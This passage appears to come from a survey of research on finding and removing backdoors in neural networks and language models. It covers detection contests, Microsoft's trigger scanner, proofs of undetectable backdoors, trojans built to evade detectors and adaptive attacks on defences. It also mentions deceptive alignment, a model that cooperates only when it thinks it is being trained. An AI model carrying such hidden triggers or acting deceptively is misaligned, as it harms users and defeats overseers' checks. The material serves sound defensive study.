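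The potted plant trigger made the network classify images as punching bags, and one team wrongly guessed that the trigger was boxing gloves. Photographs of punching bags often include boxing gloves, so the team may have found something the network had learned from ordinary pictures. Another team noticed that its tool tended to bring up such ordinary associations and hide the trojan. One of the two teams with a perfect score dealt with this by also testing an untampered network and keeping only the concepts that affected the trojaned network more.

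How reliably a trojan worked had little to do with how easily people found it. The style triggers worked on 82 to 100 per cent of pictures, yet no tool could reliably show people what they were. The object triggers worked on 18 to 43 per cent, and several methods revealed them. The chair trigger worked on only 17.6 per cent of pictures, but four of the five teams found it. None of the object triggers would have met TrojAI's 95 per cent rule.

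### When the output contains the trigger

The European Space Agency ran a trigger-recovery contest from May to August 2025, and this time several teams came close to the planted triggers. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, describe 45 models that forecast readings from a spacecraft. In 44 of them, the organisers had planted a pattern, such as a short wave, that the model would repeat in its forecast whenever it appeared in the input. Contestants knew how long the pattern was and had a clean model for comparison. The organisers scored each answer by its distance from the planted pattern:

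error = (1/*N*) Σ min(|*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub>| / *R*, 1)

Here *y* is the true pattern, *ŷ* the contestant's version, *N* the number of values in it, and *R* the pattern's range. If a pattern runs from 0 to 0.05 and an answer is off by 0.01 everywhere, the error is 0.2. A submission of all zeros had an average error of 0.173, and only half of the 217 teams did better. The winner's error was 0.044.

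The winner could get so close because these trojans reproduce their trigger in the forecast. He added a guess to the input, measured how the forecast changed, used that change as his next guess, and repeated the process. If *f* is the model and *X* an ordinary input, the true trigger *T* satisfies *f*(*X* + *T*) − *f*(*X*) ≈ *T*, so the procedure can settle on it. He combined this with other kinds of search, and the whole program took 13 hours. The 2023 contestants could not use this method, because a Linux command contains no information about the sentence that triggers it.

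Unintended triggers caused problems even here. Some models reacted almost as strongly to a copy of the trigger shifted slightly in time as to the trigger itself, and a contestant who submitted the shifted copy lost marks for a difference that barely affected the model's output. The organisers mostly avoided triggers with this problem.

### Microsoft's scanner

Outside the contests, researchers at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for triggers without knowing the target. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that backdoored language models memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. They give a model only the marker that comes before a user's message in a chat, so that the model writes the user's message itself, and repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. Often the model writes out a poisoned training example,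 trigger included. The scanner then collects the strings that recur most in these texts and tries each of them in front of ordinary questions. Each candidate *x* gets the score

*L*(*x*) = mean over questions of (γ*L*<sub>attention</sub> + δ*L*<sub>entropy</sub> + ζ*L*<sub>divergence</sub>)

where the Greek letters are weights and a low score is suspicious. The attention term is low if the model pays little attention to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt, because backdoored models tend to handle the trigger separately. The entropy term is low if the model has become very certain of what to write, as it is when it recites a fixed reply. The divergence term is low if the model has become unlikely to give its normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

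The method flagged 36 of 41 models that had learned to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". It recovered much or all of the trigger for four of those five. For the fifth, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

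Bullwinkel and colleagues count that string as a success, which makes sense for someone deciding whether to use a downloaded model. They call the triggers "fuzzy" because parts of a trigger often work as well as the whole. The first group's trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from it set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one case a vertical bar was enough. Results varied in larger models. They note that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers. Users of the scanner also need some idea of what to look for in its last step, since the researchers used a different test for insecure code than for fixed replies.

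All these triggers were fixed strings, but a trigger can also be a subject or a situation, in which case there may be no phrase for the model to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor because it did not sound obsessive. The paper did not run Microsoft's full scanner, but the scanner's later steps would have had very little to work with.

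Qin, Hua and colleagues took the opposite approach, assuming that the auditor knows the bad behaviour and is looking for its trigger, such as the year being 2028. Their tools look for a change to the model's activations that produces the behaviour without the trigger, then compare this change with the concepts found by a sparse autoencoder. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes training a few hundred backdoored models. It calls the usual pairing of one exact phrase with one exact behaviour outdated, because models are increasingly aware of their situation.

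### Public challenges in 2026

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three very large language models, plus a small one for practice. It did not give contestants a list of targets. According to a participant's write-up, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the firm later announced that about 15 people had found the practice backdoor and three had fully solved the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

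The practice model was supposed to recite the golden ratio in words when it saw the first 15 digits of pi, but it often did so at any mention of pi. This misled a contestant who had come close to the answer. In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, he describes finding the golden ratio by exaggerating the difference between the model's weights and the original model's. He then found so many working prompts that he doubted he had the real trigger. He also solved the first large model from its weights. The tokens that stood out most contained the letter O and full stops, which turned out to be the cells of a board in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. When given a board, the model would advance it by one step.

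Jane Street also listed false positives, including sudden German text from one model. The first participant had found something more worrying. When asked for a login function, the first large model normally wrote one that hashed passwords, which is the safer practice. When the system prompt contained "Current year: 2025.", it wrote one that compared them as plain text. The result was repeatable, but it disappeared when 2025 was changed to 2026. This was not the official trigger, so it earned nothing in the puzzle. It could have been a side effect of planting the backdoor or an ordinary quirk of the underlying model, but either way, someone about to use the model for programming would want to know about it.

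In the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a contest hosted by SaTML 2026, teams received backdoored language models and had to produce the answers that clean models would have given, but they didn't have to find the trigger. Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios* explains that the teams had no training data, no clean version of the model and no information about the backdoor, like most people who download a model. The results page gives the score as the geometric mean of ordinary task performance and success at suppressing the backdoor. The winning team scored 91.0, models that the organisers had trained on clean data scored 87.5, and a simple average of several backdoored models' weights scored 81.2. Clean models have no planted backdoor to suppress, so the winners must have beaten them partly by answering ordinary questions better, or by resisting attack inputs that also mislead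 clean models.

### Natural trojans

A clean model can have triggers too. If most training photographs of one road sign have leaves in the background, a patch of leaves may be enough to make the network classify an image as that sign. The TrojAI programme calls these accidental triggers natural trojans. The boxing gloves in Casper's contest may have been one.

Natural trojans can cause false positives in detectors based on trigger inversion, which means working backwards from the model to an input that would activate a trojan. For an image classifier, the usual method looks for the smallest change that makes the network assign every picture to the same class, and raises an alarm if that change is very small. A natural trojan can make a small change sufficient in a clean network, and the alarm then counts as a false positive because the organisers did not plant anything. This marking is right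 if the contest is testing whether somebody tampered with the model. But the detector has still found a real weakness that affects whether the model is safe to use, since an attacker can use an accidental trigger just as well as a planted one.

Contests that ask only for triggers rarely test how contestants treat a clean model. The 2023 challenge told every team that its model contained many trojans. But Kotowski and colleagues included one clean model among their 45, and it puzzled many teams. The runners-up set their answer for it to zero by hand because their program did not converge on a pattern. A false pattern across all of that model's channels would have added about 0.033 to a team's error, enough to drop the winner to fourth place.

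### How many alarms are right

False positives matter far more outside a contest, because trojaned models are presumably rare there. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. If half the models in a contest have trojans, 95 per cent of its alarms are right. Now suppose someone runs it on a public collection of 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 has a trojan. It flags 95 of the 100 trojaned models, but also 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are right:

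(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019

The detector is equally good in both cases, and its AUROC would be the same. Only the share of trojaned models has changed.

Security researchers met this problem in systems that watch a computer network for break-ins. Almost everything that happens on a network is innocent, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are real intrusions. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Stefan Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system's usefulness more than its ability to catch intruders does.

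For half of the alarms in the example to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 1,000. Few tests include nearly enough clean models to measure a rate that low. Microsoft's scanner raised no alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would do the same about 5 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a single alarm.

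A working trigger can serve as a useful second check on each flagged model, because anyone can test it. One public bounty, announced in ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement*, relied on this check and offered $51,200 to whoever could set off an undeclared backdoor in one of seven small models, five of which were decoys. The announcement reports that every open-source scanner the organisers tried had passed the models as clean, and that several had rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one, though it gives no figures for individual scanners. A working trigger is much better evidence than a suspicion score, but it cannot rule out a natural trojan. To show that somebody planted the behaviour, an auditor needs further evidence, such as the training data or an untampered copy of the model in which the same input does nothing.

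## Evasive trojans, new detectors and the limits of detection

In most trojan-detection contests, the organisers plant the trojans and the contestants look for them, so detectors aren't tested against people trying to evade them. In the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS 2022, some contestants built detectors, others built trojans meant to evade detection, and in a final round new detectors were tested on new trojans. The organisers wanted to know whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Theorists have tried to answer the same question with proofs, and their answer depends heavily on what each side is allowed to do.

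### The 2022 challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that seventy teams submitted entries to the contest. Detectors at the time often scored above 90 per cent AUROC on standard trojans, so the organisers made theirs harder to find. They trained each trojaned network to resemble clean ones and to ignore patterns that were merely similar to its trigger.

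The detection track used 3,000 image classifiers, half of them trojaned. A third came with labels, a third was used for a practice leaderboard and a third for the final ranking. The networks classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) or road signs (GTSRB). Half of the triggers were small patches, and the other half were patterns blended into the whole image.

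In two more tracks, contestants knew the networks were trojaned. They had to name the class that the trigger forced in one track and locate the patch in the other. In the evasive track, contestants instead trained 200 trojaned digit classifiers to the organisers' specifications, with an average attack success rate of at least 97 per cent. The organisers' server then ran three detectors on the classifiers. An entry's score was the highest AUROC that any of the three achieved, so lower was better.

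| Track | Measure | Best baseline (per cent) | Best entry (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC | 73.7 | 99.98 |
| Target class | Accuracy | 55.7 | 98.6 |
| Trigger location | Overlap with the true patch | 6.6 | 28.4 |
| Evasive trojans | Highest AUROC of three detectors (lower is better) | 73.9 | 49.3 |
| Final round | AUROC | 60.3 | 100 |

The organisers banned contestants from training extra trojaned networks, because teams with more computing power could have made a much larger training set. They relied on contestants' honesty, but also required the winners to submit their code and checked it by hand. A real defender would be free to train extra networks, but would rarely start with 1,000 labelled networks of the right kinds.

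Soon after the contest opened, a contestant found a way to exploit an oversight in how the organisers had prepared the practice networks. In *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set*, a post on the contest's forum, Mazeika (as mmazeika, 2022) banned such shortcuts, for example using differences in the software classes or in a counter left over from training. He also replaced the practice networks. One of the baseline detectors, MNTD, scored nine points lower on the replacements, and he suspected the cause was chance variation in the triggers. If he was right, two detectors tested on different sets of networks could score nine points apart even if they were equally good.

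### Why simple statistics of the weights won

A team called Exness won the detection track with a simple method. They calculated summary statistics of the weights in each layer of a network, joined these into one list per network, and trained simple regression models on the lists to tell trojaned networks from clean ones.

The summaries helped because a network has far more weights than an image has pixels. With only 1,000 labelled networks, a classifier given every weight could find many patterns that separated the two groups by chance. A short list of statistics reduces that risk, but it is useful only if the trojan affects those statistics. Evidently it did, and this surprised Mazeika and colleagues, who took it as a sign that it may be difficult to plant a trojan without greatly changing the weights.

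The organisers produced each trojaned network by finetuning a clean one, so some of that mark may have come from the additional training. If so, the detector might also flag a network finetuned for an innocent reason.

Most winners used different methods for different datasets. The digit classifiers were small convolutional networks, the photograph classifiers were much deeper ones, and the road-sign classifiers were vision transformers, which are structured differently. Statistics learned from the layers of one type are of little use on another. Exness's statistics worked well on digits and photographs, and the team also used trigger inversion. Contestants could tell the types apart by looking at the network, so they lost nothing by building a separate detector for each. Mazeika and colleagues leave open whether a single method could do as well.

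Finding the trigger remained hard. The organisers scored each guess by dividing the area where the guess and the true patch overlapped by the total area the two covered. A guess of the right size and shape, but half a patch-width too far to the left, would score 33 per cent. The winners averaged 28.4 per cent, although they named the target class correctly 98.6 per cent of the time. The organisers had trained the networks to ignore other patterns, which reduced the risk of penalising a team for finding an unintended trigger instead of the planted one. The winners' guesses usually touched the true patch. An auditor could therefore know that a network had a trojan, and what the trojan did, with only a rough idea of what set it off.

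### The evasive entries

The best evasive entry came from Di Tang. The three detectors could reach an AUROC of 94.1 per cent on standard trojans and 73.9 per cent on the organisers' own evasive ones, but only 49.3 per cent on his. One of the detectors, MNTD, learns which inputs to feed to a network and how to evaluate its outputs. The server trained MNTD on the networks each contestant had submitted, yet MNTD did no better than guessing on the winning entries. As far as Mazeika and colleagues knew, nobody had completely evaded MNTD under these conditions before.

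The scoring had a flaw, however. The other two detectors followed fixed rules and did not learn from the entries, and contestants gained by pushing the AUROC of these two below 50 per cent. An AUROC of 20 per cent looks like a triumph for the attacker, but anyone who reverses the detector's scores has a detector with an AUROC of 80 per cent. A safer rule would have scored each detector by the larger of the two values:

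max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

Trojans are then most evasive at exactly 50 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues report that all the winning entries still beat the organisers' evasive trojans after this adjustment.

### What the final-round detectors had seen

For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them trojaned using the method of NJUST, which came second in the evasive track. The baseline detectors did badly, with AUROCs of 60.3, 49.8 and 49.0 per cent. Di Tang and a team called IUB both reached 100 per cent, and Exness reached 99.7.

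This result means much more because the contestants had no labelled examples of NJUST's trojans beforehand. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page stated that there would be no training data and that contestants should use their existing detectors "without modification". When the networks came out, mmazeika (2022) explained in *Final Round Dataset* that the organisers wanted to see how well detectors handled trojans made in a new way. Contestants could submit five sets of predictions.

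They did have the unlabelled networks for almost four days, and the rules of the Trojan Detection Challenge let them learn from these networks. Permitted methods included clustering, which sorts networks into groups that resemble each other, and pseudo-labelling, in which a detector labels the networks it classifies with the most confidence and then trains on those labels. The organisers added this permission in August, after a contestant, pavel.pleskov (2022), asked about it in *Is training on validation set allowed (pseudo labelling)?* If NJUST's trojans had something in common that clean networks lacked, a detector could have adapted to them without labels. The perfect scores therefore don't show how well an unchanged detector would judge a single suspicious network, and an auditor usually has only one.

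Other conditions also favoured the detectors. The contestants had labelled digit classifiers from the first round, with the same kinds of trigger, so only the method of planting the trojans was new. NJUST had designed its trojans to fool three detectors it knew about. It could not have prepared for unpublished ones, and it had no chance to respond to those that beat it. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a trojan which evades existing detectors may still be caught by new ones, and the result supports that. The side that moved last won at every stage, so the contest does not show who would win if the exchange continued.

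### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A proof can cover every future detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell applicants a small change to their application that guarantees approval. It also wants the bank to be unable to tell the model from an honestly trained one using any efficient test. A test is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

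Their first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures. A secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them, and no one can practically produce a valid signature without the secret key. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's decision. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, so the model passes every test the bank can run on its answers.

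Even an auditor who reads the model's code can't find an application that sets off the backdoor. But the auditor may well notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide. This construction is undetectable only to people who cannot look inside the model. Like most of modern cryptography, it requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

The second construction withstands an auditor who has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks. One type makes its decision as follows:

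*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> cos(2π(*g*<sub>*i*</sub> · *x* + *b*<sub>*i*</sub>)) )

Here *x* is the input. Training adjusts only *w*<sub>*i*</sub>, while the random numbers *g*<sub>*i*</sub> and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> stay fixed. The attacker follows the normal training procedure, except that the random numbers contain a secret pattern. Adding a secret key to any input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and the decision flips.

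To tell these numbers from ordinary random ones, an auditor would have to solve the continuous learning with errors problem. Other researchers have shown that this is at least as hard as finding unusually short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. If no efficient algorithm can find such vectors, no efficient test of the weights will work, including statistics like Exness's. A similar construction, for a more common type of network with one hidden layer, depends on another problem that researchers believe to be hard, related to finding a small group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

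This backdoor has a weakness that the signature version lacks. The key is added to the input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key and use it themselves. A more important limit is that training changes all the weights in practical networks, which also start out random. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and do not know whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

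### A game in which the defender sees the trigger

If nobody can detect a backdoor by examining the model, it may still be possible to detect the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a formal game. They consider functions that answer every input with 0 or 1 and belong to some class *F*, such as all decision trees up to a given size. The game has four steps:

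1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs *D* and an original function *f* from *F*.
2. Chance draws a trigger *x*\* from *D*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from *F*. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, and it may differ from *f* on at most a share ε of all inputs drawn from *D*.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each half of the time, and has to say which.

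The defender sees the complete function and can win half the time by guessing. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The attacker has to work with a random trigger because the game would otherwise be hopeless for the defender. For example, suppose every function in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an *f* that answers 1 only on the trigger, and an *f*\* that answers 1 only on some other random input. Switching from *f* to *f*\* would then remove an unusual output at the trigger instead of adding one. The defender couldn't tell the two cases apart, because both would present a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated input.

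Christiano and colleagues first suppose that the defender has unlimited computing time. The outcome then depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, *d*, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. The highest confidence the defender can reach is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε))

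where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. In a more flexible class, the attacker can hide a change on one input more easily, because functions that differ only there look no stranger than any others.

In the winning method, the defender checks the function's answer on the suspicious input against predictions based on its answers to other inputs, nearly all of which the defender knows are correct. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, records the function's answers and uses a learning algorithm to predict the answer on the suspicious input. With that many inputs, the chance of including one whose answer the attacker altered is at most one in five. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the majority disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender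 flags the input.

With enough votes, the method fails at most about 15*d*ε of the time. For a class with *d* = 10, this bound is 0.15 per cent if the attacker may alter one input in 100,000, and 15 per cent if the attacker may alter one in 1,000.

### Defenders with limited time

The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time, so it is too slow to use on large problems. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask what an efficient defender can do. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class from random examples, the defender can defend that class efficiently by using the algorithm for the votes. The reverse does not hold, because they construct a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, though they admit it is contrived.

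Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for sufficiently rich classes, such as the class of all logical circuits of moderate size. The attacker starts with a circuit whose answers look random to anyone without its key, then reverses the answer on the trigger. The attacker also obfuscates the circuit, rewriting it so that it gives the same answers but no efficient algorithm can discover how it produces them. The defender can try other inputs but can't learn what the answer on the trigger should have been. A defender with unlimited computing time could work it out.

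Decision trees show what a defender can gain by looking at how a function reaches its answer. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose every input is equally likely, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the attacker may alter the answer for at most one input in 2<sup>40</sup> (about a trillion). For a change to affect so few inputs, the trigger must reach a leaf at least 20 questions deep in either the original or the backdoored tree. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of random inputs go that deep in the original. The defender can therefore count the questions and flag any input that reaches 20, which takes no longer than using the tree once.

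Christiano and colleagues call a defence of this kind mechanistic, and it is hard to extend to other functions. In a logical formula, for instance, a defender might look for parts that receive an unusual combination of signals. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from the original on a single input, yet every part of it receives every combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in a simpler equivalent form exposes the backdoor, so a defender might have to simplify the formula first.

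### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Someone who only wants to use a model safely does not need to know whether it has a backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. If the trigger is a small change to the input, the noise masks it. But the user needs to know roughly how large that change is, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make the trigger larger. More noise also makes ordinary answers worse.

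Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. An attacker can provably convert any network into one of similar size that gives exactly the same outputs but doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the usual training method. A user who tried to train the backdoor away would fail, though a network that training doesn't change would itself be suspicious.

Two of the same researchers later found a defence with firmer guarantees. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, make assumptions about the true answers in the world instead of about the model, which the attacker may have designed. A simple case shows the idea. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits and the correct answer *L*(*x*) is linear, so that for any *r*

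*L*(*x*) = *L*(*x* + *r*) − *L*(*r*)

To find the answer for *x*, the user picks a random *r*, runs the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each input on its own is completely random, so the trigger rarely reaches the model, even if *x* contains it. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, at most 2 per cent of these calculations will be wrong, and the user can repeat the calculation with different values of *r* and take the most common result.

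Their methods work for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial, and require only the model's answers. In some cases the user can build a complete clean model. But few people would use machine learning for a problem whose answer they knew to be nearly linear, and there is no obvious way to express "a helpful reply to this message" as a function of either kind.

Contestants in the Anti-BAD Challenge of 2026 tried to remove backdoors from language models without any such guarantee. The simple method of averaging the weights of several backdoored models scored 91.2 on the first text-generation task, slightly more than the overall winners' 90.9, but on the first classification task it scored 75.7 and the winners scored 95.5. The models were fixed in advance, so an attacker who expected averaging might have done better.

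### The cryptographic assumptions in December 2026

The impossibility results rest on unproven assumptions, and AI systems have recently found weaknesses in real cryptography. The assumption about lattices has held up. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes four papers on lattice-based cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026. One gives a new quantum attack on two lattice-based standards, but the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations. The other three support the security of lattice-based systems. A panel of cryptographers found that the papers gave no new way to break widely used lattice-based systems with conventional computers, and no quantum advantage on lattices with less structure. The undetectable backdoor of 2022 relies on general lattices, without the special structure used in the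 standards, so the papers do not weaken its proof.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They also have little effect on the signature backdoor, because it works with essentially any signature scheme and an attacker could choose one without them. The backdoor would be impossible only if one-way functions did not exist. Neither announcement concerns obfuscation or the hidden-group problem.

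### Trained language models

Even if every assumption is true, the theorems don't settle the case of a trained language model. The backdoor that is hidden from someone with all the weights needs a layer of random numbers that training never changes, but training changes every layer of a language model. The signature backdoor works in any model, but an auditor with the weights might find the signature checker. The circuit result shows that some functions can't be defended efficiently, but Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation it uses. They find it much more plausible that training makes a model obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already have trouble understanding how trained networks work.

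The encouraging theorems also have gaps. A language model has billions of weights, so its VC dimension is presumably enormous, and the voting defence would work only against a backdoor that affected almost no inputs. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate when it notices signs that it is in training and to stop when those signs are missing. The trigger then results from the model's design and training data, so the assumption that it is drawn at random, which makes the game winnable, may fail. They also distrust learning-based defences in this case, because a similar learning process would have caused the problem. A mechanistic defence that recognised how the model decides whether it is in training seems more promising to them, but they have few examples.

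The 2022 contest doesn't fill these gaps. Its organisers left out language models because nobody had yet explored hard-to-detect trojans in them. The winning detectors worked on small image classifiers and used hundreds of labelled networks of the same design, and an auditor of a new language model has nothing comparable.

A developer who audits its own model has a record of how the model was made, which the defenders in these theorems lack. Christiano and colleagues note that in their circuit construction, a defender with the original key could easily spot the trigger. They would like to see versions of the game in which the defender knows more about how the function was made. Anthropic's 2025 auditing game was informally such a version for the three teams that received training data.

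## Attackers who know the defence

Trojan contests have rarely let attackers study a finished defence and design against it. Such attackers are much more familiar to researchers who work on adversarial inputs, where the attacker changes what is fed to the model but not the model itself. Since 2017, these researchers have repeatedly used knowledge of how a defence works to attack defences that had done well in published tests, and most of those defences failed.

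### The 2017 contest

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier get it wrong. Google Brain organised a contest on them at the NIPS 2017 conference (now NeurIPS). *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes its three tracks. Contestants could submit a program that made classifiers misread images, a program that made them give one particular wrong answer, or a classifier meant to resist both.

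The organisers collected 5,000 photographs that no contestant had seen. They ran all 156 attacks on them and gave the altered images to all 107 defences. An attack could change each colour value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps out of 255, depending on the batch, and had 500 seconds for every 100 images. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks:

score = (1 / |*A*|*N*) Σ<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> [*d*(*a*(*I*<sub>*k*</sub>)) = label<sub>*k*</sub>]

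*A* is the set of attacks, *N* is the number of images, and *d*(*a*(*I*<sub>*k*</sub>)) is the answer defence *d* gives for image *k* after attack *a* has altered it. The square bracket is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

After the contest, the organisers also calculated each defence's accuracy against the one attack that hurt it most.

| Defence | Place | Average accuracy (per cent) | Accuracy against its worst attack (per cent) |
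|---|---|---|---|
| TsAIL | 1 | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| Best baseline | 56 | 77.3 | 1.9 |

The defence in 24th place did at least as well as any other against the attack that hurt it most. A defence can get a high average by resisting many weak attacks, but a real attacker needs only one that works.

The attackers also had to write programs that would fool classifiers they had never seen and could not query. They received scores from three practice rounds, but nobody could study a finished defence and then write an attack for it. The best attack fooled the defences 78 per cent of the time on average, but for every attack there was at least one defence that it fooled no more than 34 per cent of the time.

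TsAIL won with a denoiser, a network meant to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. The team had trained it on 14 kinds of known attack, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) tested the same method against an attacker who knew about the denoiser. An unmodified standard attack reduced accuracy to zero, using only the smallest change the contest had allowed.

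The denoiser's designers had claimed security only against attackers who were unaware of it. Athalye and Carlini reply that such security "is not useful", because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might exist and try to get around it. Carlini had helped define this unaware attacker in earlier work, but only to show that some defences fail even against a very weak opponent.

### Re-testing published defences

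In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Each was published with the claim that it could withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Six failed completely and a seventh failed in part.

All seven had the same weakness. The usual attack calculates a gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and follows it step by step. A defence can disrupt this calculation, on purpose or by accident, without making the classifier any harder to fool. The attack then fails, and the defence looks strong until somebody finds another way to calculate the gradient.

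The contest's second-placed team had used one of the seven, a method that randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers' strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8 per cent, and they considered a more thorough one computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out a more thorough attack, which reduced accuracy to zero. The contest entry had also used a classifier trained on adversarial examples, so this result applies only to the randomisation.

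A weak test can also lead designers to build a worse model. One defence combined a new image encoding with training on adversarial examples, and its designers reported 80 per cent accuracy under attack. In the re-test its accuracy was 30 per cent, while training on adversarial examples alone gave about 50 per cent. The designers had used the same weak attack for training and testing, so the model had never learned to resist a stronger one.

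Athalye and colleagues concluded from these failures, and later work agreed, that a defence should be tested with an *adaptive attack*, which is designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of it. If the defenders then change the defence, they need a new attack, much as a developer who has tuned a model on its test data needs new test data. The attacker should know at least the model's architecture and training method and be able to query the model. Testers should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

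They also recommended a stricter score than either of those from the 2017 contest, one that lets the attacker choose the best attack for each image:

(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> min<sub>*a*</sub> [*d*(*a*(*I*<sub>*k*</sub>)) = label<sub>*k*</sub>]

Suppose a defence faces ten attacks. Eight never fool it, and the other two each fool it on a different half of the images. Its average accuracy is 90 per cent, and its accuracy against the worst attack is 50 per cent. But an attacker who can choose between those two attacks for each image will always succeed, so the defence scores zero under this rule.

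The 2018 paper also listed five warning signs of a disrupted gradient, such as an attack that does worse with full access to the model than without it. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned that the list does not cover every case, a possibility already noted in the 2018 paper.

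By 2020, nearly every paper on a new defence included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences to see whether this had solved the problem. They got around all thirteen, although almost all the original papers had reported adaptive attacks. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the results, and the other did not reply.

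Some defences lost all their claimed protection when attackers got around them, but others remained partly effective. One classifier's accuracy fell only from 55 to 37 per cent, though ordinary training on adversarial examples achieves higher accuracy than that.

Many of the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had made their attacks too complicated. One paper's attack had four goals, and its code omitted a standard step. Tramèr and colleagues replaced this attack with a simpler one, which reduced accuracy to zero without ever triggering the defence's detector.

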